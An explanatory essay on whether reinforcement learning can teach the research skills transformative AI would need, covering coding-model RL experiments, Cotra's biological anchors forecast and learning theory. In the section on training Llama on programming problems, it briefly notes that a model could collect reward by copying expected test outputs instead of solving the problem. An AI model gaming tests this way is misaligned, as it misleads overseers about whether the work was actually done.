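# Can reinforcement learning by trial and error teach the tasks that transformative AI needs, and how far can meta-learning shorten the search?

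## What trial-and-error training is, and what it would have to teach

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system attempts a task many times, receives rewards for how it does, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore defined the problem as learning by trial and error in a changing environment. RL produced programs that mastered chess and Go. It has also become a standard way to improve the code written by language models, the systems behind chatbots, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*.

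AI forecasters have asked whether the same process, with enough computing power, could teach the hardest intellectual work that people do, such as original scientific research, or whether that would take more tries than anyone could arrange. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a case that it could in a series of essays in 2021, and also set out his doubts.

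### One try at a programming problem

Every RL system runs the same loop. The learner has a *policy*, a rule (now usually a neural network) that picks the next *action* based on what the learner has observed so far. The environment returns a new observation and, sooner or later, a number called the *reward*. One complete try, from start to final reward, is an *episode*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

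Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, applied this loop to Meta's Llama 3.1 language models and a collection of competitive-programming problems called CodeContests. Here the policy is the language model. The first observation is the text of a problem, and an action is a whole program. Software runs the program on a few public tests. If any of them fails, the error messages go into the conversation and the model writes another version. The episode ends when the public tests pass or after three programs, and the software then runs a larger set of hidden tests. The reward is +1 if every test passes and −1 if any fails, with a penalty of −0.2 for a reply that contains no valid code. The hidden tests are included because, with only the public ones, a model could collect the reward by copying the expected outputs into its next answer instead of solving the problem.

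The training algorithm then *updates* the model. It compares the reward with a forecast from a second network, which is trained alongside the model to estimate how well an episode will turn out from a given point. The difference between reward and forecast is the *advantage*. The update makes the tokens (word fragments) in the program more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it started. After 8,000 updates, the larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 40.1% of the test problems within three programs, up from 27.5% before training.

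A common variant omits the second network. Li and colleagues had their models write 16 programs for each problem and compared the programs with each other. The advantage of program *i* is (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If a passing program scores 1, a failing one scores 0, and four of the 16 pass, the mean is 0.25, each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each failing one gets about −0.6. With 64 problems per update and 768 updates, one training run used about 786,000 programs, or more than 220 tries at each of its 3,521 problems. This was an academic experiment on small models, whereas the developers of the coding model Qwen3-Coder ran 20,000 environments in parallel, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

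### How it differs from imitation

No one shows the model a correct program at any point in this loop. In this respect RL differs from *pretraining*, the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model reads an enormous body of text, written mostly by people, and learns to predict each next token. Murphy classes pretraining as a kind of imitation, because the right answer at every step is whatever the human writer put there. A model that has only been pretrained is called a *base model*. Developers often follow pretraining with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates worked examples that people have prepared.

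In RL, by contrast, the environment does not tell the learner which action would have been best, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses this point to distinguish RL from supervised learning. The learner finds out little more than how well it did. A program of a thousand tokens gives a model a thousand corrections if it is imitating, but perhaps only a single pass or fail if it is learning from reward. The advantage is that people need to know only how to check the task, not how to do it. Murphy therefore sees RL as a way to surpass the best examples that people can supply.

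In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky uses "trial and error" more loosely, to describe all training of neural networks. In one of his examples, a speech recognition system gets a recording, guesses at the words, gets the right answer, and repeats this millions of times. That is supervised learning in the vocabulary above, and by his usage next-token prediction would count as trial and error too. So even if RL turned out to be far too slow a way to teach science, his claim could still hold if a model learned the same skills from reading.

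### Why the tries can run out

Four terms describe what makes RL costly, and the programming case illustrates each of them.

A reward is *sparse* when it comes rarely, often only once at the end of an episode. In the scheme with 16 programs, a problem that none of them solves gives every program the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. In one of the runs by Li and colleagues, 819 of the 3,521 training problems had no passing program among the samples. The group also tried partial credit, a reward equal to the share of tests passed, which sped up early learning but did not improve the end result. The trained model solved 40.9% of test problems at the first attempt, against 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward, and with 16 attempts it did slightly worse (55.6% against 57.6%). Partial credit didn't help more because the share of tests passed is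 a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. A crude brute-force program can pass most tests, while one that needs a single small fix may fail many. This suggests that a more frequent reward helps only if it reflects real progress towards a correct solution, though the result may not hold beyond the models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and the one family of algorithms tested.

*Exploration* means trying actions whose results are unknown in order to find better ones. A language model explores by choosing tokens partly at random, so 16 tries at one problem differ. But if a good solution has a one-in-a-billion probability under the policy, ordinary sampling will almost never find it.

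*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of many actions led to the reward. As *Ockhamareto* (2026) points out, the standard group-comparison method gives every token in an attempt the same credit, whether or not it helped. This may be tolerable for a page of code. It is a bigger problem when the reward comes only after a long episode of reading and editing files, running commands and running tests across a whole software repository, the kind of work that *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) deals with.

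*Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves per unit of experience. Murphy warns that common RL methods can be very sample-inefficient, which matters most when each interaction with the real world takes a lot of time or money. A failed program wastes a little computer time, but a failed laboratory experiment can waste weeks.

### The tasks that matter

The term *transformative AI* comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It means, roughly, AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could meet his more detailed definition in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, at a cost comparable to human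 wages. Or it could drive the change itself, for instance through autonomous weapons or surveillance. This is a high bar. *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that the industrial revolution changed measures of human well-being and empowerment more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

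By 2021 Karnofsky had narrowed his attention to science. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he asks about AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress, whether as one system or as many working together. Elsewhere in the series he says this would include learning science from teachers, textbooks and homework as effectively as a person can, and advancing it just as effectively by asking questions, doing analyses and writing papers.

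To show how RL might in principle reach such tasks, he imagines a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". The moves are things like downloading papers, taking notes and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges scores how fast the work advances science. He calls this wildly impractical. An episode might last months, and the reward would depend on the judges' opinions. In the programming case, episodes were short, a computer could run any number of them, and tests determined the reward.

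### Karnofsky's argument and his doubts about it

Karnofsky's essays summarise a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the cost of training a model from the model's size and the length of the task.

The opening premise is that enough tries would teach the key tasks. Karnofsky's example is AlphaZero, the game-playing program that began with random moves and became very strong by playing against itself. Sceptics reply that human reasoning involves a true understanding that no amount of training by present methods will produce. Karnofsky is unpersuaded, partly because he doubts there is a firm line between understanding and very good pattern recognition, and partly because he thinks the sceptics have not said clearly enough what machines would fail at. He adds that even if AI does need some fundamental advance, the forecast would be wrong only if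 researchers failed to find it for decades. These are reasons not to rule the premise out, but they fall well short of showing that it is true, and Karnofsky lists it first among the method's uncertain assumptions.

The other premise is that developers can get enough computing power to run all the tries. Each try costs more when the model is bigger or the task is longer. In 2021 he estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on a task where each try takes days, weeks or months of thinking would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. But computation is getting cheaper and AI companies are spending more, and Cotra's report projects both trends forward until companies can afford the training.

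The date at which such a run becomes affordable would then set an upper limit on how long transformative AI is likely to take. Karnofsky argues for this reading in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by blind trial and error at very long tasks, but if that method would work, a better one can only bring the date forward. Because he is unsure that it would work, the limit is soft, and he gave even odds of transformative AI by 2060 and two-in-three odds by 2100.

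He has doubts about both premises. He grants that some tasks may not be learnable, even with large amounts of trial and error. And besides paying for processors, someone has to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which may be prohibitively hard. The second doubt looks more pressing, because it could prevent training even if the learning method is adequate. Gehring and colleagues could use more than 12,000 existing problems that came with tests, but nobody has a comparable set of open scientific questions with a quick way to tell good answers from bad ones.

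Karnofsky also saw two ways in which the argument might overstate how much training is needed. One is *meta-learning*, which means training a system on the task of being trained, so that it later picks up new skills from few examples. As far as he knew in 2021, this had not yet had great success. It still bears on his two key tasks, because a system that had learned, through an enormous number of tries, to study from a textbook as a person does might then need far fewer tries to become a working scientist. The other is to combine many specialised systems. Some might write papers, some design manufacturing processes and some judge whether a result is original or mistaken, while "manager" systems assign the work. Each could develop around its own market and source of feedback. He thought this was perhaps the most likely way for the forecast to be too cautious, and he did not expect a single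 "master run" in which one system learns everything.

### Three meanings of "alone"

When people ask whether RL *alone* could teach such tasks, they may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean RL *from a blank network*, whose connections start out random, so everything it learns comes from reward. AlphaZero is the usual example.

They may mean RL *on a base model*. The model has already absorbed a great deal of human writing, and the question is whether reward can supply all the ability that imitation did not. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Murphy describes. The company took a base model and applied RL directly, using mathematics and programming problems with known answers. The model did very well on tests of those subjects and less well on general reasoning, and for the version called DeepSeek-R1 the company brought supervised fine-tuning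 back in. (The Llama models of the programming example are a less pure case, because they had gone through instruction training before the RL began.)

Or they may mean *unaided* RL, without search, planning or a human-designed curriculum. AlphaZero started blank, but it isn't unaided in this sense because it relies on tree search, a hand-programmed algorithm that looks ahead through possible moves before the program chooses one.

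Success in one of these senses carries over poorly to the others. An untrained network can start learning chess from random moves because they still lead to finished games with a winner, but random actions in a laboratory would almost never produce a discovery to learn from. RL on a base model is probably the sense that matters most for when transformative AI arrives, since a developer who wants results has no reason to discard what people have already written down.

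## Estimates of the cost from the length of a task and from evolution

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the report behind Karnofsky's cost figures, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody can measure this directly, so she started from quantities in biology, which she called anchors, such as the computing power of a human brain and all the computation that animal brains have done since neurons first evolved. Her estimates run from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). For the estimates she trusted most, the biggest unknown was how long a learner has to wait for useful feedback.

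### The formula

Cotra's main estimates assume a neural network of the 2020 kind, scaled up until it does roughly as much computation as a human brain. The cost of training it is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does in one *subjective second*, meaning the amount of experience a person would have in a second. Her central value is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain.
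- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Her central value is about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.
- K and α determine how many samples the model needs, which is K × P^α. Cotra based them on the training of existing networks. In a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many samples.
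- H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds in one sample.

To improve a model, a training algorithm has to determine whether a small change makes it better or worse, and H is the average amount of experience this takes. H may be about one word for a model learning to predict text, but it could be the whole game for a model learning a game with no feedback until someone wins. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, quotes Cotra's list of factors that increase H, which includes sparse or noisy rewards, consequences that take a long time to play out, and situations that are rare but very important.

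With the central values, P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. Training takes 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP if each sample lasts one second, and 2 × 10³⁸ if each lasts a year. These results are close to the ends of Cotra's own range, 10³¹ to 10³⁸, but the match at the low end is partly luck, because her 10³¹ is the median for a band of short horizons centred on 32 seconds, and the formula gives 2 × 10³² for 32 seconds. She combined whole probability distributions, so multiplying central values doesn't reproduce her medians exactly. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, rounds the formula to H × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is lower still. None of these figures is accurate to better than about a factor of ten.

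Cotra gave each estimate a weight, her probability that it best describes the minimum computation needed:

| Estimate | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Cost scales up from what one brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is typically about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with H in years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
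| Medium horizon | H is typically about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | H is typically about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Cost is about what animal brains computed over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that training would cost more than any of these.

At the price Cotra used for 2020, 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, even training with a one-second horizon would cost $65 trillion. With a one-year horizon, the formula requires 650 trillion samples, each a year long. Cotra recognised that such training could not run in real time with people giving the feedback, so the model would have to run much faster than a person and rely on human contact for only a tiny proportion of its data.

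### Why the horizon might be short or long

Cotra guessed that short-horizon training could automate, or make much more efficient, more than 5% of economically valuable work. One of her examples is telephone customer service. Developers would first train a model to predict internet text, then to predict what representatives said in transcripts of real calls. They would then connect it to live calls and improve it with RL, using ratings from customers or supervisors as the reward. The horizon would be at most as long as a call. She expected it to be much shorter, because much of the difficulty lies in producing sensible English, where feedback comes with every word, and because a good reply usually depends on what the caller has just said.

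She had similar hopes for routine programming, scheduling, finding citations, and repetitive factory jobs such as tying knots. All of this work consists of short, fairly similar tasks, and people can supply either examples to imitate or an environment to practise in.

Research is harder to fit into this pattern. A model might spend subjective years trying to prove a theorem before anyone could judge the attempt, and if it learns only from that judgement, H is measured in years. But Cotra expected long horizons mainly because a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and selecting better learners over worse ones may have taken evolution whole generations.

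### Ways to shorten it

Cotra also listed ways in which researchers might train a model for long tasks without making it sit through so many of them.

People could reward steps that tend to lead to good results later. Adults do this when they praise a child for doing homework or brushing their teeth, so the child doesn't have to wait decades for a reward. But someone has to know which steps are good, and that is often unclear in original research.

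Developers could also train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. AlphaZero's network similarly learns to predict the result of its tree search. People also break long projects into stages. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who spent twenty years building Facebook, moving from programming the site to raising money and hiring.

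Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones, as when a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic on short sums can do longer sums. Or the long part of a task may be easy to learn. In Cotra's toy example, an agent has to learn how to move its body, which is complicated, and that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning to move takes many samples, but the feedback is immediate. Learning to keep going left takes very few samples, each 10,000 steps long. With 999 one-step samples for every long one, the average length is only about 11 steps. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, which beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Its fast combat was good enough to make up for mediocre strategy.

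The size of this effect depends on how few long samples a model needs. If 1% of samples last a year and the rest last a second, the average is still 3.7 days, because the long samples make up almost all of the total time. Cotra tried another rule, in which a fixed share of the samples goes to one-second skills, the same share of what is left goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She didn't know which was nearer the truth, and said that different intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to.

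### Evolution as an existence proof

Natural selection is one search by trial and error that is known to have worked. Without a teacher or a plan, it produced people who can do science. If researchers had enough computing power to repeat the process, they would have some reason to expect the same result. This is why the evolution anchor can serve as the kind of upper limit Karnofsky wants.

Cotra got her estimate by multiplying the time since neurons evolved by the computation nervous systems did at any one time. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She took a typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and assumed a population of 10²¹. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Worms account for most of the total because there are so many of them.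 By her figures, all the human brains alive today do slightly less computation than the world's nematodes.

This probably overstates what engineers would need. Natural selection tries random changes and keeps those that survive, whereas gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how to change each parameter to improve the result. Cotra compares evolution with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft and took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Brains did that much computation in less than a second of evolutionary history, so if the two methods were equally efficient, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison is loose because StarCraft is a much narrower problem than staying alive, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Evolution also wasted computation, because the number of animals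 depended on food and space rather than on how much computation the search needed, and luck often decided which animals reproduced.

The estimate is also incomplete because it covers only nervous systems. Animals evolved among weather, terrain and predators, and a computer repeating the process would have to simulate some of this. Cotra's formula also has no term for the environment, because she expects it to take much less computation to run than the model. That assumption is reasonable for programming, where the environment is a set of tests. It is harder to accept for a simulated natural world, although nobody knows how much detail such a world would need, and very simple games played for an extremely long time might be enough. Cotra adds that for the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the few neurons.

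She put the chance that training would take more computation than her evolution estimate at about 10%. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50% or more. Even if she is right, evolution found an animal that could learn, and that animal needed a long cultural history before it did any science. Evolution is therefore stronger evidence that blind search can find a good learner than that reward can train a scientist directly.

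### Task lengths since 2020

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each model's *task time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's March 2026 correction lowered the recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's May 2026 chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

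The computation used to train these models is far below Cotra's estimates. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, according to Alexander's retrospective on her forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He also cites data from the research group Epoch that training computation grows 3.6-fold each year. Six years at that rate would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50,000 times below Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹. This figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement of any particular model. Better algorithms have also tripled the value of each FLOP every year, according to the same data. Including that improvement gives the equivalent of about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, still well below the median.

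The formula can still hold even though models now do work that takes a skilled person hours. The 10³¹ figure is for a brain-sized model that can transform the economy, which today's models haven't done. For smaller models the formula gives much smaller numbers. Cotra's worked example was a model with 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She estimated that training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million. (The printed calculation has 10¹¹ parameters, but the answer is right for 3 billion.) Hour-long horizons are therefore affordable within her framework if the model is small enough.

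METR's horizon and Cotra's also measure different things. METR tests a finished model on tasks and measures their length by how long they would take a person. Cotra's H is the amount of experience needed during training to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A model trained entirely on feedback about single words could still complete a day-long task, if the short skills carry over. METR's horizon is also not a measure of how long a model can work unattended. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), explains that it is the amount of human labour a model can replace, and thinks many people overstate its precision.

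Alexander seems to merge the two quantities when he says that METR's results rule out Cotra's estimate for a horizon of seconds because models long ago mastered tasks that take people seconds. But a short H does not mean that transformative AI would do only short tasks. If models trained mostly on short samples can now do a day's programming, that favours the short-horizon estimate.

How strongly it does so depends on training details that are mostly not public. The AI Futures Project guessed that about 90% of a model's training is predicting the next token and another 9% is simple coding problems or short essays. It also quotes METR's researchers, who thought the faster growth since 2024 might come from RL that rewards the outcome of a many-step task. If so, some of the progress came from training with longer horizons, as Cotra's long-horizon view would predict. The METR trend may also hold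 only for coding. So the long-horizon view looks weaker than it did in 2020, but a model's ability to do a day of programming doesn't show that it can learn to do a year-long research project without practising on such projects.

### Whether horizon length drives the cost

Some critics go further and say that H has little effect on how much compute training takes. Their best argument is that a model gets feedback on every token it predicts during pretraining, and that learning to predict gives it concepts it can use for many other things. A fairly small number of long tasks might then be enough to turn this knowledge into the ability to plan and carry out a project. Cotra reports that several researchers she spoke to found it plausible that prediction would account for most of the compute.

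The critics' argument works only if a model needs very few long samples. To keep the average below 1,000 seconds, the top of Cotra's short band, no more than about one sample in 30,000 could last a year. Out of 650 trillion samples, that would still allow 20 billion year-long tries, far more than anyone could arrange. For the critics to be right in practice, a pretrained model would have to learn long tasks from thousands or perhaps millions of tries, so the number of long samples it needs can't grow with its size in the way the formula assumes.

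Critics also point out that studies of how performance grows with model size and data include no term for horizon length. If H really multiplied the amount of training needed, they argue, researchers would have noticed. This seems less persuasive, because the best-known studies used models trained to predict text, where the horizon is always short, so they could hardly have detected the effect of a long one. A better version of the objection is that brains and neural networks don't have to wait for the final reward to learn. Both can learn continually by predicting what they will observe next, and the more they learn this way, the less the wait for a reward matters.

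Alexander's more practical reason for thinking the horizon didn't matter much is that the high and low estimates roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one would barely change the forecast. He also says that the difference between horizons barely matters compared with the exponential growth in computation and algorithms. This overstates the case, because Cotra's short and long medians differ by a factor of ten million. If effective computation grows 10.7 times a year, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch's data, covering that difference takes about seven years. At the 3.6 times a year that Cotra expected, it takes more than twelve.

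### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's forecast for transformative AI centred on the 2050s, which by 2026 seemed too late to most people who follow the question, including Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten, he attributes most of the error to her estimate of how quickly better algorithms make training cheaper. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while the later estimate is 200%. Her estimates of the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation were close.

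The 30% came mainly from a single paper. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra adjusted the rate downwards because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Alexander thinks she should have adjusted it upwards, because by 2020 matching AlexNet was an easy problem with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models still had plenty. Even without her adjustment, the paper's rate would have been far too low.

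Tom Davidson revised the model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's newer figures into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030.

Cotra had warned about this kind of error. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her numbers as "very much in flux", and she said in the forecast itself that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She now works at METR and still finds that she underestimates the pace of progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she says the forecasts of software engineering ability she made in January 2026 soon looked much too conservative.

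*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that the hard part was always to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. But the corrections that bring the date forward to 2030 are about how fast effective computation grows, and give little evidence about how much is enough. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it will reach about 2 × 10³³ FLOP in 2030, between Cotra's short- and medium-horizon medians. Her estimate of the requirement will remain untested until someone builds transformative AI. If that takes much less than 2 × 10³³ FLOP, her estimate was too high.

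## What mathematics says about learning from reward

Cotra's formula multiplies the computation needed for training by the horizon length, so a task ten times as long takes ten times as much computation to learn. Mathematical work on RL gives a much wider range of answers. In the worst case, the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of steps, and no realistic amount of computing power is enough. In easier cases, the number of tries hardly depends on the task's length. The difference depends largely on how often the learner succeeds by luck at the start, how much information each reward provides, and how easily the learner can trace a reward back to particular actions.

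### The policy gradient

Most RL on language models uses some version of the *policy gradient*, a rule for turning rewards into changes to the network. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, start from its simplest form. After one episode, the learner changes its parameters by

Δθ = η × R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

- θ stands for the network's parameters and Δθ for the change to them.
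- η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the change.
- R is the reward for the whole episode, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
- sₜ is what the learner has observed by step t, and aₜ is the action it took there. For a language model, these are the text so far and the next token.
- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action.
- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely.
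- Σₜ adds up these directions over all the steps of the episode.

The logarithm corrects for how often the policy picks each action. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so a rare action produces a larger update when it occurs. Without this correction, the learner would reinforce actions merely because it takes them often. The correction makes the average update over many episodes point in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

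A policy that almost never succeeds changes very little, on average, with each try. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and a single parameter controls the probability p that it picks the right one. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Under the usual logistic formula, a right choice changes the parameter in proportion to 1 − p, and a wrong choice leaves it unchanged. Right choices make up a fraction p of the tries, so the average change is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is one half, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and about a millionth when p is one in a million.

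### Finding the first reward

Suppose a learner is rewarded only for opening a lock, which takes L correct choices in a row, with A options for each. A random guess at the whole sequence is right with probability 1/A^L, so a learner that guesses at random needs about A^L tries, on average, before it sees any reward. For 20 choices, that is about a million tries with two options each and 10²⁰ tries with ten.

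A learner that never repeats a failed sequence only halves the average number of episodes needed. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that no algorithm can do better than this on every task. For any algorithm, there is some environment with T steps and A actions where it needs about A^T/2 episodes to have even odds of finding the best policy. The proof uses what is essentially a combination lock. All failures look the same, so a failed try rules out one sequence and gives no hint about the rest.

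A better starting policy changes the numbers enormously. If the learner already gets each step right with probability p, it completes L steps with probability p^L:

| Chance of getting each step right | Success over 20 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.9 | 12% | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% |

A policy with a 12% success rate succeeds often enough for RL to learn from. At 200 steps the same policy almost never succeeds, and it would need to get 99% of steps right to succeed about as often. Training on the shorter task might improve it that much, if both tasks use the same skills. The table's success rates are also too low for many kinds of work, because they are calculated as if a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. Programmers and scientists often notice a mistake and go back to fix it.

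### What the base model has to supply

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove results of this kind for language models. They count separately how many responses the learner generates and how many it submits for a reward. They measure how good the base model is with the *coverage coefficient*. For each possible response, they divide its probability under the best policy that training could reach by its probability under the base model, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. A large value means poor coverage. If the best policy writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in two million attempts, the coefficient is at least a million. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses the learner has to draw from the base model before it finds a good one.

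Their main lower bound shows that poor coverage makes learning slow for any algorithm. The learner must either get a reward for at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of responses that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on how far training may move the model from where it started. In the proof, the base model rarely produces the one good response. The learner can search through parameter settings, which takes exponentially long, or keep drawing responses until the good one turns up.

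The number of rewards needed can stay small even when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many responses but, in its first phase, obtains a reward only when a response differs enough from those already scored. This would be valuable in science, where a model can generate ideas quickly but testing one may take months. But the algorithm relies on the strong assumption that only the last layer of the model learns and that the reward is in effect a linear function of features the model already computes. Each reward then carries information about many untested responses, whereas in the combination lock it carries information about almost none.

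Coverage of whole responses can also be very poor even when the base model is only slightly worse at each step. If the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to pick the right token each time, the coefficient for a response of n tokens can reach 2^n. Foster and colleagues give another algorithm, whose running time depends on the per-token ratio of 2 rather than on 2^n, provided that the best policy has the same token-by-token form as the model. The algorithm returns to partly finished responses and explores from there, which works for a written proof because a computer can restore half of it exactly, but is usually impossible for a laboratory experiment.

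Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied the policy gradient itself, again with only the last layer learning. In their setting each prompt has exactly one right response, which is N tokens long with k options for each token. If the base model produces that response with probability α, a version of the policy gradient can bring the error down to ε with about

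(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the right token from the wrong ones. If α is 12%, then 1/α is about 8. If α is one in a million, 1/α is a million. And where the base model does no better than chance, 1/α is k^N, the same as for the lock.

This limits how far RL can improve average performance. Pretraining on n examples reduces the error to around 1/(γ²n), and the model may be guessing on all the prompts it still gets wrong. In the worst case, lowering the error further with pass/fail rewards then takes exponentially many checks, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that no other learning algorithm would do much better. They report a similar pattern in the language model Qwen3-8B, whose post-trained version still failed on the mathematics problems that the base version had no measurable chance of solving.

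Their setting is harsher than most real work because only one response is right. A theorem may have many acceptable proofs, and a program can be written in many ways, each of which adds to the model's chance of success.

### How much information a reward carries

Even when successes do arrive, each of them carries little information. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

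−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%, because a more predictable result gives the learner less information.

The formula also explains why the lock with two options at each of 20 steps takes about a million tries to open. Specifying the right sequence takes 20 bits, but a random try succeeds so rarely that its result carries only about 0.00002 bits. Collecting 20 bits at that rate takes about a million tries.

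*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information a model gets from rewards and from next-token prediction. A model like GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 possible tokens, so learning which one comes next gives it at most about 16 bits. Once the model knows how common each token is, it gains only about 11 bits. Late in training, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain.

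Suppose a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether its answer was right. It gets at most 1 bit of information for the whole episode. The same number of tokens in late pretraining would supply about 30,000 bits, and this ratio grows in proportion to the length of the episode. Ord guesses that tasks at the limit of what the model o3 could do, which took people about an hour and a half, needed a million tokens of output. Overall, he estimates that this kind of training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining.

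One run in the programming experiment by Li and colleagues used about 786,000 programs. With pass/fail rewards, the results contain at most one bit per program, or less than 100 kilobytes in total. A model with billions of parameters can hold vastly more. If RL had to teach the model to program from scratch, 100 kilobytes of information would be far too little.

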